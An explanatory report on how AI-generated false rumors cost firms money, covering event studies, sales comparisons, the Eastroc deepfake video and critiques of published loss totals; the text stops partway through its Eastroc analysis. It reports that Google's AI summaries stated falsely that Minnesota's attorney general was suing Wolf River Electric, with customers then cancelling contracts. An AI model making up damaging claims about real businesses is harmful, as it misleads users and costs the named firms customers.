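# Economic damage to firms from AI-generated false rumors

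## How a false rumor costs a firm money and how the cost is measured

An AI-generated false rumor is a false claim about a firm, made through text, images, sound or video that someone created or altered with AI, whether or not they meant harm. The term also covers false statements that an AI system produces by itself when a user asks about a firm. Forged press releases and tales of contaminated food moved share prices and sales long before AI, but AI has made convincing fakes cheap to produce and has introduced false claims that no person wrote.

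Firms hit by a false rumor often estimate the damage, usually as the drop in their stock market value or the sales they believe they lost. The estimates range from a few hundred thousand dollars to billions. They measure different things, and some of the largest are for money the firm never had to pay.

### Three kinds of rumor

*Characterizing Fake News Targeting Corporations* (Zhou, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024) sorts corporate fake news by whether its maker intends to deceive and whether the maker intends to harm. An inaccurate leak about a product release may involve neither intention, while an invented scandal about an executive involves both. The paper also counts true but damaging news, such as reports of layoffs, that someone circulates to hurt a competitor. This report excludes true news because it is not a false rumor, but includes false claims that result from careless errors.

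It helps to separate AI-generated rumors by how they come about. A deliberate fake, such as a forged announcement or a cloned voice of the chief executive, is meant to mislead people about a particular firm. Its maker may want to profit from a fall in the share price or to damage a rival. Mass-produced clickbait earns its operator advertising money from page views. The operator has a language model write articles by the hundred and may not care which firms appear in them.

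An AI system can also produce a false rumor by itself, with no one directing it. According to the complaint in Wolf River Electric's *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025), employees of the Minnesota solar contractor discovered on or around September 2, 2024 that Google was publishing a statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the government had never sued the company. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes a similar error in a German case, where Google's AI summary linked two publishing companies to a warning notice about an unrelated firm.

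The effect of a false AI answer is harder to measure than that of a forged press release, which has a time stamp and a public audience. An AI answer reaches one user at a time, its wording can change from day to day, and the firm may learn of it only when customers start to cancel. The September date in Wolf River's complaint, for example, is when the firm discovered the false text, which may already have been online for some time.

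### Who loses what

Investors can react to a false rumor within seconds. Those who believe it, or expect others to believe it, sell their shares, and the price falls. The fall in price multiplied by the number of shares is the market-value loss, the source of most headline figures. This is a paper loss to shareholders. The firm's cash is unchanged, and the lower share price hurts the firm directly only if it does something that depends on that price while it is low, such as issuing new shares or using them to pay for an acquisition.

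A false rumor costs a firm money when it drives customers away. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes a customer who ended a $150,000 contract for a solar system with the company, Wolf River, after reading Google's text about it. The firm's loss is somewhat less than $150,000, because it saves the panels and labor for the cancelled job. The loss is the profit on the sale plus any costs the firm can no longer avoid. Part of the money may go to rivals, as Wolf River's chief executive said that competitors brought up the false claim in meetings with potential clients.

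Lenders, suppliers and business partners can also withdraw or ask for stricter terms. Banks are the extreme case because their depositors are their lenders. In May 2019, a false, human-made rumor on WhatsApp set off a run on the British lender Metro Bank. Velikonja (2012) argues in *The Social Cost of Financial Misrepresentations* that when firms publish false accounts of their own finances, the cost to everyone else, including workers, suppliers and rivals, far exceeds the cost to shareholders. This argument applies only partly to rumors. False accounts often hide a real weakness, and many of the firms that publish them go bankrupt, whereas a firm targeted by a false rumor is as sound as it was before, at least until its partners start acting on the rumor.

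The firm also pays lawyers, press officers and perhaps an advertising agency to respond to the rumor, even if hardly anyone believes it. The press rarely reports these costs, but they are the easiest to prove because the firm has invoices for them.

False rumors may also harm employees. Zhou and colleagues compared fake news links in Reddit comments with share prices and employee reviews for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Heavily targeted companies had slower stock growth and more employees who mentioned stress. These results don't show how much damage fake news caused, because the stock growth data start in 2014 and the Reddit comments start in 2016, so some of the slow growth came before any of the rumors they counted.

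### Paper losses and realized losses

A fall in a firm's market value can differ from the money people actually lose, as an older hoax, made by a person rather than AI, shows. In August 2000 Mark Jakob sent a forged press release about Emulex, a Californian technology company, to Internet Wire, a news distributor where he had worked. The release stated that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that the company was lowering its reported earnings and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating it. According to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), the share price fell from $103.94 to $43.00 in 16 minutes, reducing the company's market value by $2.2 billion. The Nasdaq exchange halted trading, the hoax was discovered, and the share closed that day at $105.75.

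The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million and Jakob's profit at over $240,000. The investors' losses were one-twentieth of the $2.2 billion fall in market value because few of the firm's shares were traded. A drop of $61 a share that adds up to $2.2 billion implies about 36 million shares, but only 2.3 million changed hands during the 16 minutes. If all of those had been sold at the lowest price, the sellers would have lost about $140 million. Shareholders who did not sell finished the day slightly above the price at which the fall began.

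Anyone who bought at $50 and held until the close gained what the seller had lost. Davis (2010), in *Are Investors' Gains and Losses from Securities Fraud Equal Over Time?*, calls this equality a mathematical certainty when fraud affects only the prices at which investors trade with one another. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel had drawn a stronger conclusion from it in 1985, arguing that an investor with a diversified portfolio will gain from such trades about as often as they lose, so the gains and losses cancel out.

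Davis disputes that last step using the example of a coin toss. A player who wins or loses a dollar on each toss breaks even on average, but the likely distance from zero grows with the number of tosses. In a simulation of ten years of trading by thirteen types of investor, the large diversified investors had average net losses near zero, but many individual runs ended far above or below it. The typical mutual fund made fewer than 13 fraud-tainted trades in the decade, too few for gains and losses to even out. Davis was studying fraud by companies, but the same reasoning applies to an investor who panics over a rumor and sells.

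When a false rumor lowers a firm's market value, the loss is partly a transfer from people who sold during the dip to people who bought during it, sometimes including the person who started the rumor. Much of the rest is a paper loss that disappears if the price recovers. Any drop that remains after the rumor has been fully corrected is the best sign in the share price of harm to the firm itself, because investors who know the story was false still expect the firm to lose customers or pay more to borrow.

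### Why a false story moves a price at all

The efficient-market hypothesis holds that share prices reflect all the information available to traders. A false claim adds no information about the firm, so rational traders should ignore it. If the price dips anyway, they should buy the underpriced shares until the price recovers.

This argument assumes that traders can tell true stories from false ones. Suppose a story would cut a firm's value by 40 percent if it were true, and traders give it a one-in-ten chance. A 4 percent fall is then reasonable, and the price should recover once the firm disproves the story. A fall that outlasts a convincing rebuttal is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, as are reversals so regular that anyone could make money by buying after each rumor. Even traders who know a rumor is false have reasons not to buy, because buying costs money, genuine bad news may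 arrive while they hold the shares, and other people's panic may get worse before it ends.

Efficiency in this sense varies in degree and speed, and the way to determine both in a given case is to measure the price reaction.

### The event study, step by step

An event study estimates how an event affected a share price by comparing the actual return with the return expected without the event. A return here is the percentage change in price over one day, including any dividend. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes the usual procedure.

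The researcher first picks an event window, the days on which to look for an effect, and an estimation window of ordinary days before it. MacKinlay suggests 120 days as one possibility and uses 250 in an example. From the ordinary days the researcher estimates a market model, a straight-line relation between the share and the market as a whole:

R = α + β × M + ε

R is the share's return on a given day, and M is the return of a broad market index. β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, α is the share's average return when the market's return is zero, and ε is the part of the share's return that the model does not explain. σ is the standard deviation of ε and measures how much the share's return normally varies for reasons unrelated to the market.

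The expected return on a day in the event window is α + β × M, using that day's market return. The abnormal return (AR) is the difference:

AR = R − (α + β × M)

Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return (CAR). To judge whether it is unusual, the researcher divides it by the volatility one would expect over a window of L days:

z = CAR ÷ (σ × √L)

If the event had no effect, z would fall outside −1.96 to +1.96 only about 5 percent of the time. The formula leaves out a small error from estimating α and β, which shrinks as the estimation window gets longer.

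A hypothetical drinks company is worth $4 billion. Estimates from its ordinary trading days are α = 0.02 percent, β = 1.2 and σ = 1.5 percent. On day 0, a fake video of a contaminated bottling line spreads, and the company disproves it that evening.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return | Cumulative abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50% | −0.58% | −6.60% | −6.02% | −6.02% |
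| 1 | +0.40% | +0.50% | +3.50% | +3.00% | −3.02% |
| 2 | +0.10% | +0.14% | +1.14% | +1.00% | −2.02% |

The first day's z is −6.02 ÷ 1.5, or about −4.0, which chance alone would almost never produce. The abnormal loss in market value is about $241 million. After three days, the estimated loss is 2.02 percent, or $81 million, with a z of only −0.78 and a 95 percent range from a loss of $284 million to a gain of $123 million. The study can show beyond reasonable doubt that the video lowered the share price, but not whether any damage remained two days later.

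A real company would have the same problem, and it gets worse with a longer window because each added day adds noise. MacKinlay warns that tests with a single event "are not likely to be useful" and recommends averaging over many. The finance professor Alon Brav and the lawyer J.B. Heaton summarize their own research in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Is the Event Study Methodology Reliable In Securities Litigation?* (2015). They report that for the largest tenth of US firms in 2014, an event had to change market value by nearly $900 million on average before a single-firm study could detect it. A finding of "no significant effect" may therefore be weak evidence that a rumor did no damage.

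One partial remedy is to stop assuming, as the z-test does, that abnormal returns follow a bell curve. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* found that the standard test performs poorly on US share data from 2000 to 2007, and instead compares the event day's abnormal return with those on earlier days. With 100 ordinary days to compare, a fall counts as unusual at the 5 percent level if it is deeper than about the fifth-worst of them. This makes false alarms rarer but does not reduce the noise in the returns.

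Event studies are also harder to interpret when the news is false. McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, list three assumptions behind the method: markets are efficient, nobody anticipated the event, and nothing else important happened in the window. If markets are efficient, a price change equals a change in the firm's value. But if the price falls on a false story and then recovers, the first day's abnormal return measured what traders feared, which may not be the damage to the firm.

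### The missing comparison for sales

Many firms that rumors hit have no listed shares, and for those that do, the share price reflects lost customers only indirectly. Sales figures are more direct, but no index gives the sales a firm would have had in the same period without the rumor. Statisticians call this outcome the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it.

Estimates of Wolf River's losses differ widely. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports that the company's complaint cited $388,000 in terminated contracts, while in correspondence with Google it put its lost sales for 2024 at nearly $25 million and sought at least $110 million in damages. The $388,000 covers customers who had signed and then left. The lost-sales figure is more than sixty times as large and has to include people who never called, so it depends on an estimate of what the company would otherwise have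 sold. Interest rates, subsidies and rivals' prices also affect demand for solar panels. The $25 million figure could be right, but the cancelled contracts alone don't establish it.

The usual approach is to find something similar that the rumor did not touch. Difference-in-differences, as economists call the method, takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in the unaffected group over the same period:

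Effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose the fake video about the drinks company circulated only in the north of the country. Weekly sales there fell from 1,000 cases to 850, while sales in the south fell from 800 to 760 because of a cool summer. Subtracting the southern drop of 40 from the northern drop of 150 gives an estimated loss of 110 cases a week from the rumor, rather than the 150 given by a before-and-after comparison of the north alone.

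The method assumes that without the rumor, sales in both regions would have followed the same trend, which can mean either the same percentage change or the same change in cases. Sales in the south fell by 5 percent, or 40 cases. If the north would also have lost 5 percent without the rumor, the rumor reduced sales there by 100 cases; if it would have lost 40 cases, the reduction was 110. A researcher can check whether the two regions moved together in earlier months, but has to assume that they would have continued to do so without the rumor.

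The comparison group may be products or firms instead of regions. If buyers switch from the drink named in the rumor to another one from the same company, using the second drink as the comparison exaggerates the company's loss. Competitors are an even worse comparison when they pick up the lost customers, because each lost sale is then counted twice, once as the victim's loss and once as the rival's gain. This is a real concern for Wolf River, given what its chief executive said about competitors. If a rumor puts people off a whole industry, rivals lose sales too, and comparing the firm with them hides part of the damage.

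### Where estimates go wrong

The most common problem in measuring a rumor's effect is other news on the same day. McWilliams and Siegel list dividends, mergers, government contracts, lawsuits, unexpected earnings and changes of executive among the events that can distort the measurement. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Brav and Heaton give the example of an abnormal fall of 4 percent in a stock's price. The event may have caused the whole fall, or it may have caused a 2.5 percent fall that coincided with an unrelated fall of 1.5 percent, or a 5 percent fall that an unrelated rise partly offset. No formula can separate these effects, but an analyst can check the day's headlines and look at trading minute by minute, which helps a good deal when the exact time the rumor appeared is known.

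A share price may also have started falling before the rumor. In MacKinlay's study of 600 earnings announcements, firms with bad news had lost 0.86 percent in abnormal returns over the 20 days before they announced it, and lost another 0.68 percent on the day. Rumors are especially likely to follow a fall, because a story of looming bankruptcy is most believable about a firm that already looks weak, and a hoaxer has reason to act when investors are nervous. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, show that the usual method works well over short windows when events arrive at random, but badly when their timing depends on market conditions or when prices are very volatile. They reanalyzed a study of firms with political connections during the 2008 financial crisis, when daily returns passed 6 percent on several event days. The large effect in the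 original study disappeared when they compared each firm with a synthetic control, a mix of other shares that had closely tracked its past returns.

The measured loss can depend on the time window used. Emulex's share price fell 59 percent in 16 minutes, but it rose almost 2 percent between the start of the fall and the close of trading. A short window includes the initial drop but not the recovery, while a window of several months includes so much other news that the rumor's share of the price change becomes guesswork.

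Finally, the best-known cases are a poor sample, because reporters write about rumors that made a share price collapse and rarely about fakes that had no effect. Statistical tests add a similar bias. Brav and Heaton consider a true effect of −2.0 percent and a test that counts only falls of more than 2.94 percent as significant, which is the cut-off for a share as volatile as the invented drinks company's. If the noise follows a bell curve, the test detects the effect only about a quarter of the time, and in those cases the measured fall averages nearly 3.9 percent, almost double the true effect.

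The solution is to start from a list of rumors instead of a list of crashes. Mitts (2020) did something close to this in *Short and Distort*, which studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on public companies and found that prices fell and then sharply reversed. The attacks were made by humans and were not necessarily false. A critic has attributed the pattern to earnings announcements made during the same periods.

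## Three views on how large the damage is

Because the evidence is noisy, people can disagree widely about how much damage the same rumors do. Some think the damage is large and growing. Others think it is mostly brief, because investors doubt strange stories and prices recover. A third group thinks the serious harm is in lost sales, damage to small firms and the cost of responding, which few people measure. Some people hold parts of more than one view.

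### Large and growing

In June 2026 a short video spread in China that seemed to show Lin Muqin, founder of the drinks company Eastroc, turning down a bottle of its energy drink. Police detained a man who they said had used AI to make up the story. According to Shenyang Evening News's *男子借助AI编造散布谣言被刑拘* (2026), Eastroc called the video a fabrication that misled consumers and investors and hurt the company's reputation.

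In *“老板不喝”竟是流量生意*, a commentary for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, Wang Fan (2026) puts the fall in Eastroc's market value at more than 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion, within a week. Wang argues that a rumor costs almost nothing to make and earns its maker money from views, while firms and their investors pay for the damage and the rebuttal. Some operators use AI to produce thousands of false items a day. Wang notes that in April, police in the city of Yantai caught several groups that had mass-produced negative posts about electric cars purely for the platforms' traffic payments. If Wang is right, the harm will keep growing, because people can profit from attacking a firm without holding a grudge against it or betting against its shares.

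Chinese authorities also describe the harm as serious. In August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases of online rumors about businesses, several of them involving AI. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports that, according to police, the culprits had damaged the reputations of companies and products and worried their users. China's official rumor-refuting platform argues in *AI造谣正在“以假乱真”* (2026) that AI is fundamentally changing online rumors, and notes that cloning a celebrity's voice costs 1.98 yuan, less than 30 US cents. Neither statement includes an estimate of firms' losses.

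Staff at the World Economic Forum hold a similar view. Serrano's *What's the real cost of disinformation for corporations?* argues that AI makes disinformation faster, more convincing and harder to detect. It quotes Matthew Blake, a managing director at the Forum, who calls disinformation "a powerful weapon to target global businesses." However, some of Serrano's evidence concerns theft by impersonation rather than false rumors. In one example, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with a fake version of the company's chief financial officer. The size of that loss did not depend on whether customers or investors heard about it.

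AI experts also expect serious harm from false information. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 of them to rate 24 risks over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts placed false information among the five most severe risks, and finance among the three most vulnerable sectors across most risks. But they were rating harm to society as a whole, including democracy. Saeri, Graham and colleagues also caution that the paper's probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies."

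### Mostly brief

Another view is that false rumors do firms no lasting harm. It rests on the efficient-market argument. Mitts's finding that prices sharply reversed after pseudonymous attacks also supports it, although people rather than AI wrote those attacks. Companies have little reason to publicize such cases, so this view has fewer public advocates.

Austin Moss, an accounting professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, comes close to this view. He and Betty Liu of Indiana University studied false articles by human authors on investment websites. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* (2025), fake news loses its influence once a company publishes its earnings, because investors then have reliable data. Listed US companies report every quarter, so a false claim about their finances would influence investors for about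 three months at most.

However, Moss does not think the damage is small. He says investors rush to trade before checking, which gives false claims "a real, immediate impact on stock prices." His work supports a limit on how long the effect lasts more than a limit on its size. It also fits some rumors better than others. Quarterly accounts can disprove a claim that a company invented its revenue, but they are less help against a video of a founder refusing the company's drink, because they can only show, months later, whether customers cared.

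The Eastroc case gives this view some support too. Terry writes in *AI flap spotlights blue-collar image holding back China's homegrown Red Bull* that the selling calmed down after the original video came out and police identified the man behind the fake. That does not necessarily mean the share price recovered. But Eastroc's Hong Kong shares had been sliding since their February listing, and an index of Chinese food and drink companies fell about 20 percent in the first half of the year, so some of the 7 billion yuan might have been lost anyway.

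### Worst where few people measure it

Shen Bin, a writer for the Shanghai news site The Paper, thinks people underestimate what he calls "lightweight rumors," one-line jokes with no source, date or place. *别低估“轻量化谣言”对企业的伤害* (Shen, 2026) argues that the harm to a product is long-term and delayed, and that a rebuttal can't fully remove it. The Eastroc joke attached a stigma to the drink without claiming that anything was wrong with it, and a laboratory test can do little to disprove a stigma. Shen also counts the billions lost in market value as serious harm, so he shares much of Wang's view.

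Liu Xiaochun, who directs a center for internet law at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes a similar argument in *涉企谣言怎么防？* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV News. Liu says that once a rumor becomes a negative stereotype, it damages a brand that the firm spent years building, that this damage is hard to repair, and that sales may fall.

Small firms may be the most exposed, since a local business can depend on a handful of reviews. Serrano gives two examples. A Californian plumbing company told a court in 2018 that a competitor's fake reviews had cut its business by 25 percent and forced it to lay off two employees. An Australian plastic surgeon claimed a 23 percent drop in the week after one fake review. Both figures come from the businesses themselves, and Serrano does not attribute any of the reviews to AI. An event study could not check the figures because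 neither business has a share price.

Responding to rumors also takes money and time. Legal Daily's commentary *严厉打击利用AI恶意伤企行为* (2026) argues that firms and entrepreneurs often lack the time and energy to refute each false story, which emboldens the people who make up the stories. The consultancy Gartner (2025) predicts that companies' spending on fighting misinformation and disinformation will pass $30 billion by 2028. That forecast covers all kinds of false information, and a firm can spend heavily on protection without ever being the subject of a rumor.

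None of these people shows that firms lose more in sales than in market value. Their case is strong mainly because so much of this harm goes unrecorded.

### The $78 billion estimate

Writers who want a single figure for the cost of false news often cite $78 billion a year worldwide, including $39 billion in stock-market losses. The figure comes from *The Economic Cost of Bad Actors on the Internet* (2019), by the economist Roberto Cavazos of the University of Baltimore. CHEQ, which commissioned the work, is a cybersecurity company that specializes in risk management for online advertising, according to the University of Baltimore's *Prof. Cavazos* (2019), so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

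The total is the sum of seven figures, most of which Cavazos took or adapted from elsewhere:

| Item | Amount | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-market losses | $39 billion | 0.05% of the value of the world's stock markets |
| Financial misinformation, US | $17 billion | Yearly cost to retirement savers of misleading advice from financial advisers |
| Reputation management | $9.54 billion | Forecast size of the whole social media management and analytics market in 2022 |
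| Health misinformation, US | $9 billion | Yearly cost of vaccine-preventable diseases in adults |
| Platform safety | $3 billion | Twitter's 2018 revenue, because Mark Zuckerberg had said that Facebook's safety budget was larger |
| Political spending | $400 million | An assumed 2% of election spending in nine countries |
| Brand safety | $250 million | Apparently the advertising revenue of extremist and disinformation websites, at least $235 million |

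Most of these items are not damage to firms from false stories about them. Several also count far more than false news could have caused. The $9 billion, for example, covers all vaccine-preventable disease in American adults, including cases unrelated to anything people read online. Yet the table omits lost sales, though Cavazos describes a London restaurant whose revenue halved after a false story that it served human meat.

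The stock-market figure is a single multiplication:

$78 trillion × 0.05% = $39 billion

Cavazos attributes the 0.05 percent to an analysis of past cases but does not show the calculation. He first describes it as "a potential loss of up to 0.05% of stock market value." In the next sentence he treats this upper limit as what investors actually lose each year, calling the $39 billion an "annual loss as a direct result of fake news."

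The eight past cases he lists are of different kinds. Two are price rises, in crude oil and in Twitter's shares. One is a fall in the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and another is a set of fraud charges with no associated price change.

The largest case by far is an error by journalists. In December 2017 ABC News wrongly reported that Michael Flynn, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, would testify that Trump had told him to contact Russian officials during the 2016 election campaign. The S&P 500 lost $341 billion in value in 28 minutes. It had recovered about 85 percent of that, reducing the loss to $51 billion, by the time ABC retracted the story after the close of trading.

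As with Emulex, the size of the loss depends on when you measure it. When prices were lowest, the loss equaled about 0.44 percent of the $78 trillion. By the end of the day it was about 0.07 percent. An estimate based on low points will be several times larger than one based on closing prices, and Cavazos does not say which he used. He also cites Yale research that found deceptive articles on investment websites raised share prices only temporarily, with a particular effect on small firms.

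The report is good evidence that a false story can briefly move hundreds of billions of dollars in market value, but it can't support an estimate of firms' total yearly losses or any claim about a trend. It also predates today's generative AI. It mentions deepfakes, but its examples are cloned voices of chief executives that criminals used to trick staff into sending money.

Others have since repeated the number with fewer qualifications. For instance, HKU Business School's *Combat Misinformation for a Stable Economy* gives the annual cost of fake news to stock markets as $39 billion, without the words "up to."

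### Later totals

A newer estimate is much larger. The French technology company Sopra Steria (2026) put the worldwide economic impact of disinformation at $417 billion for 2024, with a low scenario of $355.6 billion and a high one of $516.4 billion. Its report, *The global economic impact of disinformation*, combines earlier studies, documented cases and economic modeling. Publishing a range is an improvement on the 2019 estimate, but Sopra Steria, like CHEQ, has a commercial interest because it sells services for countering information manipulation.

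More than half of the total, $227 billion, is consumer spending influenced by fake online reviews. This spending is not the same as loss, since someone who buys a worse blender because of a fake review still has a blender, and the money the better manufacturer missed went to a competitor. Stock-market losses are a much smaller part, $60 billion according to BriefGlance's *Disinformation's Staggering $417 Billion Toll on the Global Economy* (2026). BriefGlance also reports that the researchers avoided counting the same loss twice by using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint effect among its causes.

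Sopra Steria estimates that AI increased the impact of disinformation by 15 to 20 percent. If that applied to all disinformation, AI would account for roughly $54 billion to $70 billion of the 2024 total. That range would include fraud and fake reviews as well as rumors about companies, so the damage from rumors alone is smaller by an unknown amount.

In the second edition of its study, Sopra Steria raised the total to $688 billion for 2025. *La désinformation n'a jamais coûté aussi cher* (Bernard, 2026) attributes the increase to AI, which makes disinformation campaigns faster and more powerful. For AI alone to explain an increase this large, it would have had to go from adding 15–20 percent to the total in 2024 to adding at least 90 percent in 2025. Changes in what the researchers counted could also have raised the total.

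### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence could help to settle.

- Do share prices recover, and how fully? Wang treats Eastroc's lost market value as real money that investors lost. How much of it was a lasting loss depends on how far the price came back.

- Does AI make each rumor more harmful, or only make rumors more numerous? A cheap and convincing video might persuade people whom a written post would not. But a flood of fakes could also make people slower to believe any of them, in which case the number of rumors would grow faster than the damage.

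- Do customers stop buying? Liu says only that sales may fall. The businesses that report large drops are often in court seeking compensation, and a drop can have other causes.

- Do rebuttals work? Weng Yan, an official at China's internet regulator, tells firms on CCTV News to speak up first and refute rumors firmly, then use the official refutation to get platforms to act. Wang thinks that rebuttals always arrive a step behind the rumor, and Shen doubts that even a successful one can clear a brand's name.

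- Who should pay? Moss advises companies to publish clearer accounts and investors to check claims before they trade, which leaves much of the burden on the people the rumor hurts. Wang wants penalties for everyone in the chain, from the person who posts a rumor to the provider of the tools, and wants platforms to cut off the rumor-makers' income. The commentary in Legal Daily treats AI as a mere tool and places the legal responsibility on the person who uses it. That still leaves open who pays when an AI system makes up the false claim by itself, as in Wolf River's case.

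## How fast share prices fall and how fast they recover

The fall in Eastroc's shares in June 2026 is a useful test of whether prices recover, because the rumor, the correction and the rebound all happened within eight days. But the shares had already been falling for a year, which makes the June fall hard to interpret.

### Eastroc's eight days

The fake video began spreading on Monday, June 22. According to Caixin Global, Eastroc's Shanghai-listed shares fell 8 percent, from 120.6 yuan to 110.9 yuan, by Friday, June 26, and its Hong Kong-listed shares fell more than 4 percent. Yicai's *东鹏饮料午后涨停* (2026) reports four consecutive days of losses, which suggests that 120.6 yuan was Monday's closing price and that the selling started on Tuesday.

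Eastroc said the footage came from an April 16 visit to the Chongqing headquarters of Zhang Xue's motorcycle company, which Eastroc sponsors. Haibao News's *东鹏饮料创始人不喝东鹏？* (2026) reports that Eastroc said Lin was not there and the man in the video is someone else. JRJ's *“董事长不喝自家饮料”谣言引来70亿市值蒸发* (2026) quotes the original line as Zhang gave it, a joke to an Eastroc executive, Jiang Weiwei, about whether Jiang had ever drunk an Eastroc that somebody else had paid for.

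Zhang published the original footage on the afternoon of Saturday, June 27, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *东鹏饮料紧急辟谣* (2026). Securities Times's *东鹏饮料：所谓饭局视频为凭空捏造* (2026) carried Eastroc's denial at 18:53 that day. The stock exchanges were closed, so investors could not trade on either until Monday.

Yicai reports that the shares fell and then rose on Monday, June 29. That afternoon, Shenzhen police announced that they had detained the video's maker, and the price jumped to 10 percent above Friday's close, the daily limit for such shares in Shanghai. It stayed there and closed at 121.99 yuan, 1.1 percent above the price at which the fall had begun.

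### What the 7 billion yuan measures

The headline figure is easy to check. Eastroc's *关于以集中竞价交易方式回购 A 股股份的进展公告* (2026), a stock exchange filing, gives the total number of shares as 734,199,310. JRJ has the more exact starting price of 120.63 yuan, so the fall was 9.73 yuan a share:

734.2 million × 9.73 yuan = 7.14 billion yuan

This slightly overstates the loss because it applies the Shanghai fall to every share, although the Hong Kong shares fell only about half as much. The same calculation for Monday's rise of 11.09 yuan gives a gain of 8.14 billion yuan.

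Other figures for the same event are very different. Sanyan Finance's *自家饮料连创始人都不愿喝？* (2026), posted a few hours before the denial, attributes a loss of just over 2 billion yuan to the video, counting two days of falls instead of the whole week. It also treats the quotation as genuine and suggests that a man over sixty might sensibly avoid so much caffeine.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video Causes Major Financial and Reputational Harm to Dongpeng Beverage*, an entry in its public database of AI incidents, puts the loss at "over 70 billion yuan" in text that the OECD labels as AI-generated. The figure cannot be right, because Eastroc's whole market value fell from about 89 billion yuan to 81 billion. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million, and the press reported a loss of 70 of those units, or 7 billion yuan, which was probably mistranslated as 70 billion.

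Only people who sold during those four days realized a loss, and turnover gives a rough estimate of it. Wang Fang (2026), an analyst at Hualong Securities, reports in *2026Q1其他饮料收入实现高增，公司盈利能力提升* that 17.31 percent of Eastroc's tradable shares changed hands in the month to May 7, or a little under 1 percent a day. At that pace, investors would have traded about 3.5 percent of the Shanghai shares during the four days, at an average of perhaps 4 percent below Monday's close. The sellers would then have lost around 110 million yuan, or 220 million if the video doubled trading, which is between 1.5 and 3 percent of the headline figure. Buyers who held on through the rebound gained as much.

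Eastroc could have been one of those buyers, because it was already buying back its own shares. By the time of the filing it had spent 1.04 billion yuan of a planned 1 to 2 billion, at prices between 134.20 and 154.90 yuan a share. The shares traded well below that range during the week of the rumor, so the company bought none then. A temporary fall can benefit a firm that is buying its own shares if it is free to trade at the time and confident that the price will recover.

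### How much of the fall the video caused

A full event study would use daily returns for Eastroc's shares and for the market. The starting and closing prices allow only a rougher estimate. It subtracts a guess at how much the share price would have changed without the video from the actual change, so the result depends heavily on that guess.

| Assumption about the four days without the video | Expected return | Abnormal return | Loss due to the video |
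|---|---|---|---|
| No change in price | 0% | −8.1% | 7.1 billion yuan |
| Eastroc falls at the average pace of Chinese food and drink shares in the first half of 2026 | −0.8% | −7.3% | 6.4 billion yuan |
| Eastroc matches the Shanghai index on June 23, with no change on the other days | −1.4% | −6.7% | 5.9 billion yuan |
| Eastroc keeps falling at its own average pace since January | −2.5% | −5.6% | 4.9 billion yuan |
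| Eastroc keeps falling at its own average pace since May 7 | −3.5% | −4.6% | 4.1 billion yuan |

The second row uses the 20.42 percent fall in the food and drink index that Terry reports. The third row adjusts for the market's fall on June 23, when the Shanghai index fell 1.37 percent and the Shenzhen index 3.17 percent, according to National Business Daily's *收评：创业板指低开低走跌3.84%* (2026). But metals and circuit-board makers led the falls, and more than 2,700 shares rose, so these indexes may be a poor guide to how a drinks company's shares would have moved.

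The fourth row uses a fall of 50 percent for JRJ's statement that the price had nearly halved since early in the year. The last row compares total market values because the number of Eastroc shares rose from 578 million to 734 million between the two dates, so share prices are not comparable. The company was worth 116.5 billion yuan on May 7, by Wang Fang's figures, and about 88.6 billion at the close on June 22. This 24 percent loss, in under seven weeks, came before the video could have had any effect.

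The usual event-study formula assumes that a past slide will continue, because it includes α, the share's average drift. This may seem wrong, since in an efficient market the reasons for yesterday's fall are already in the price and don't help predict tomorrow's move. A researcher who estimated α from the spring of 2026 would get a strongly negative number and end up near the bottom of the table, while one who set α to zero would end up near the top.

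The choice also determines whether the fall counts as statistically significant. Over four days, the abnormal return has to be larger than 1.96 × σ × √4, where σ is the share's normal daily volatility. If σ is 1.5 percent, the threshold is 5.9 percent, and the top three rows pass. If σ is 2 percent, the threshold is 7.8 percent, and only the first row, which makes no adjustment, passes.

Investors had other reasons to sell. JRJ reports that Eastroc's revenue growth slowed four quarters in a row, from 39.23 percent in early 2025 to 21.46 percent in early 2026, while the rebates it owed to distributors rose 70 percent in a year to 3.4 billion yuan. JRJ says the rumor amplified investors' mood more than it determined the price. Terry notes that Citigroup had recently cut its Eastroc earnings forecasts by 10 percent for 2026 and 15 percent for 2027, and roughly halved its target for the Hong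 Kong share price.

Growth in energy drink revenue also slowed, from 13 percent in the first quarter to 1.4 percent in the second (Dolphin Research, 2026). The video circulated during only the last nine of the second quarter's 91 days, and if sales normally came in evenly, even a complete stop for those nine days would not have produced the whole slowdown. Investors who followed deliveries to shops may already have known in late June that the quarter was weak, in which case some of that week's selling was a response to true information.

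### What the rebound can and cannot show

Monday's rise is better evidence than the fall that the video had lowered the price. A one-day gain of 10 percent is five times the standard deviation of 2 percent, and chance would almost never produce a gain that large. The rise also came right after an announcement about the video.

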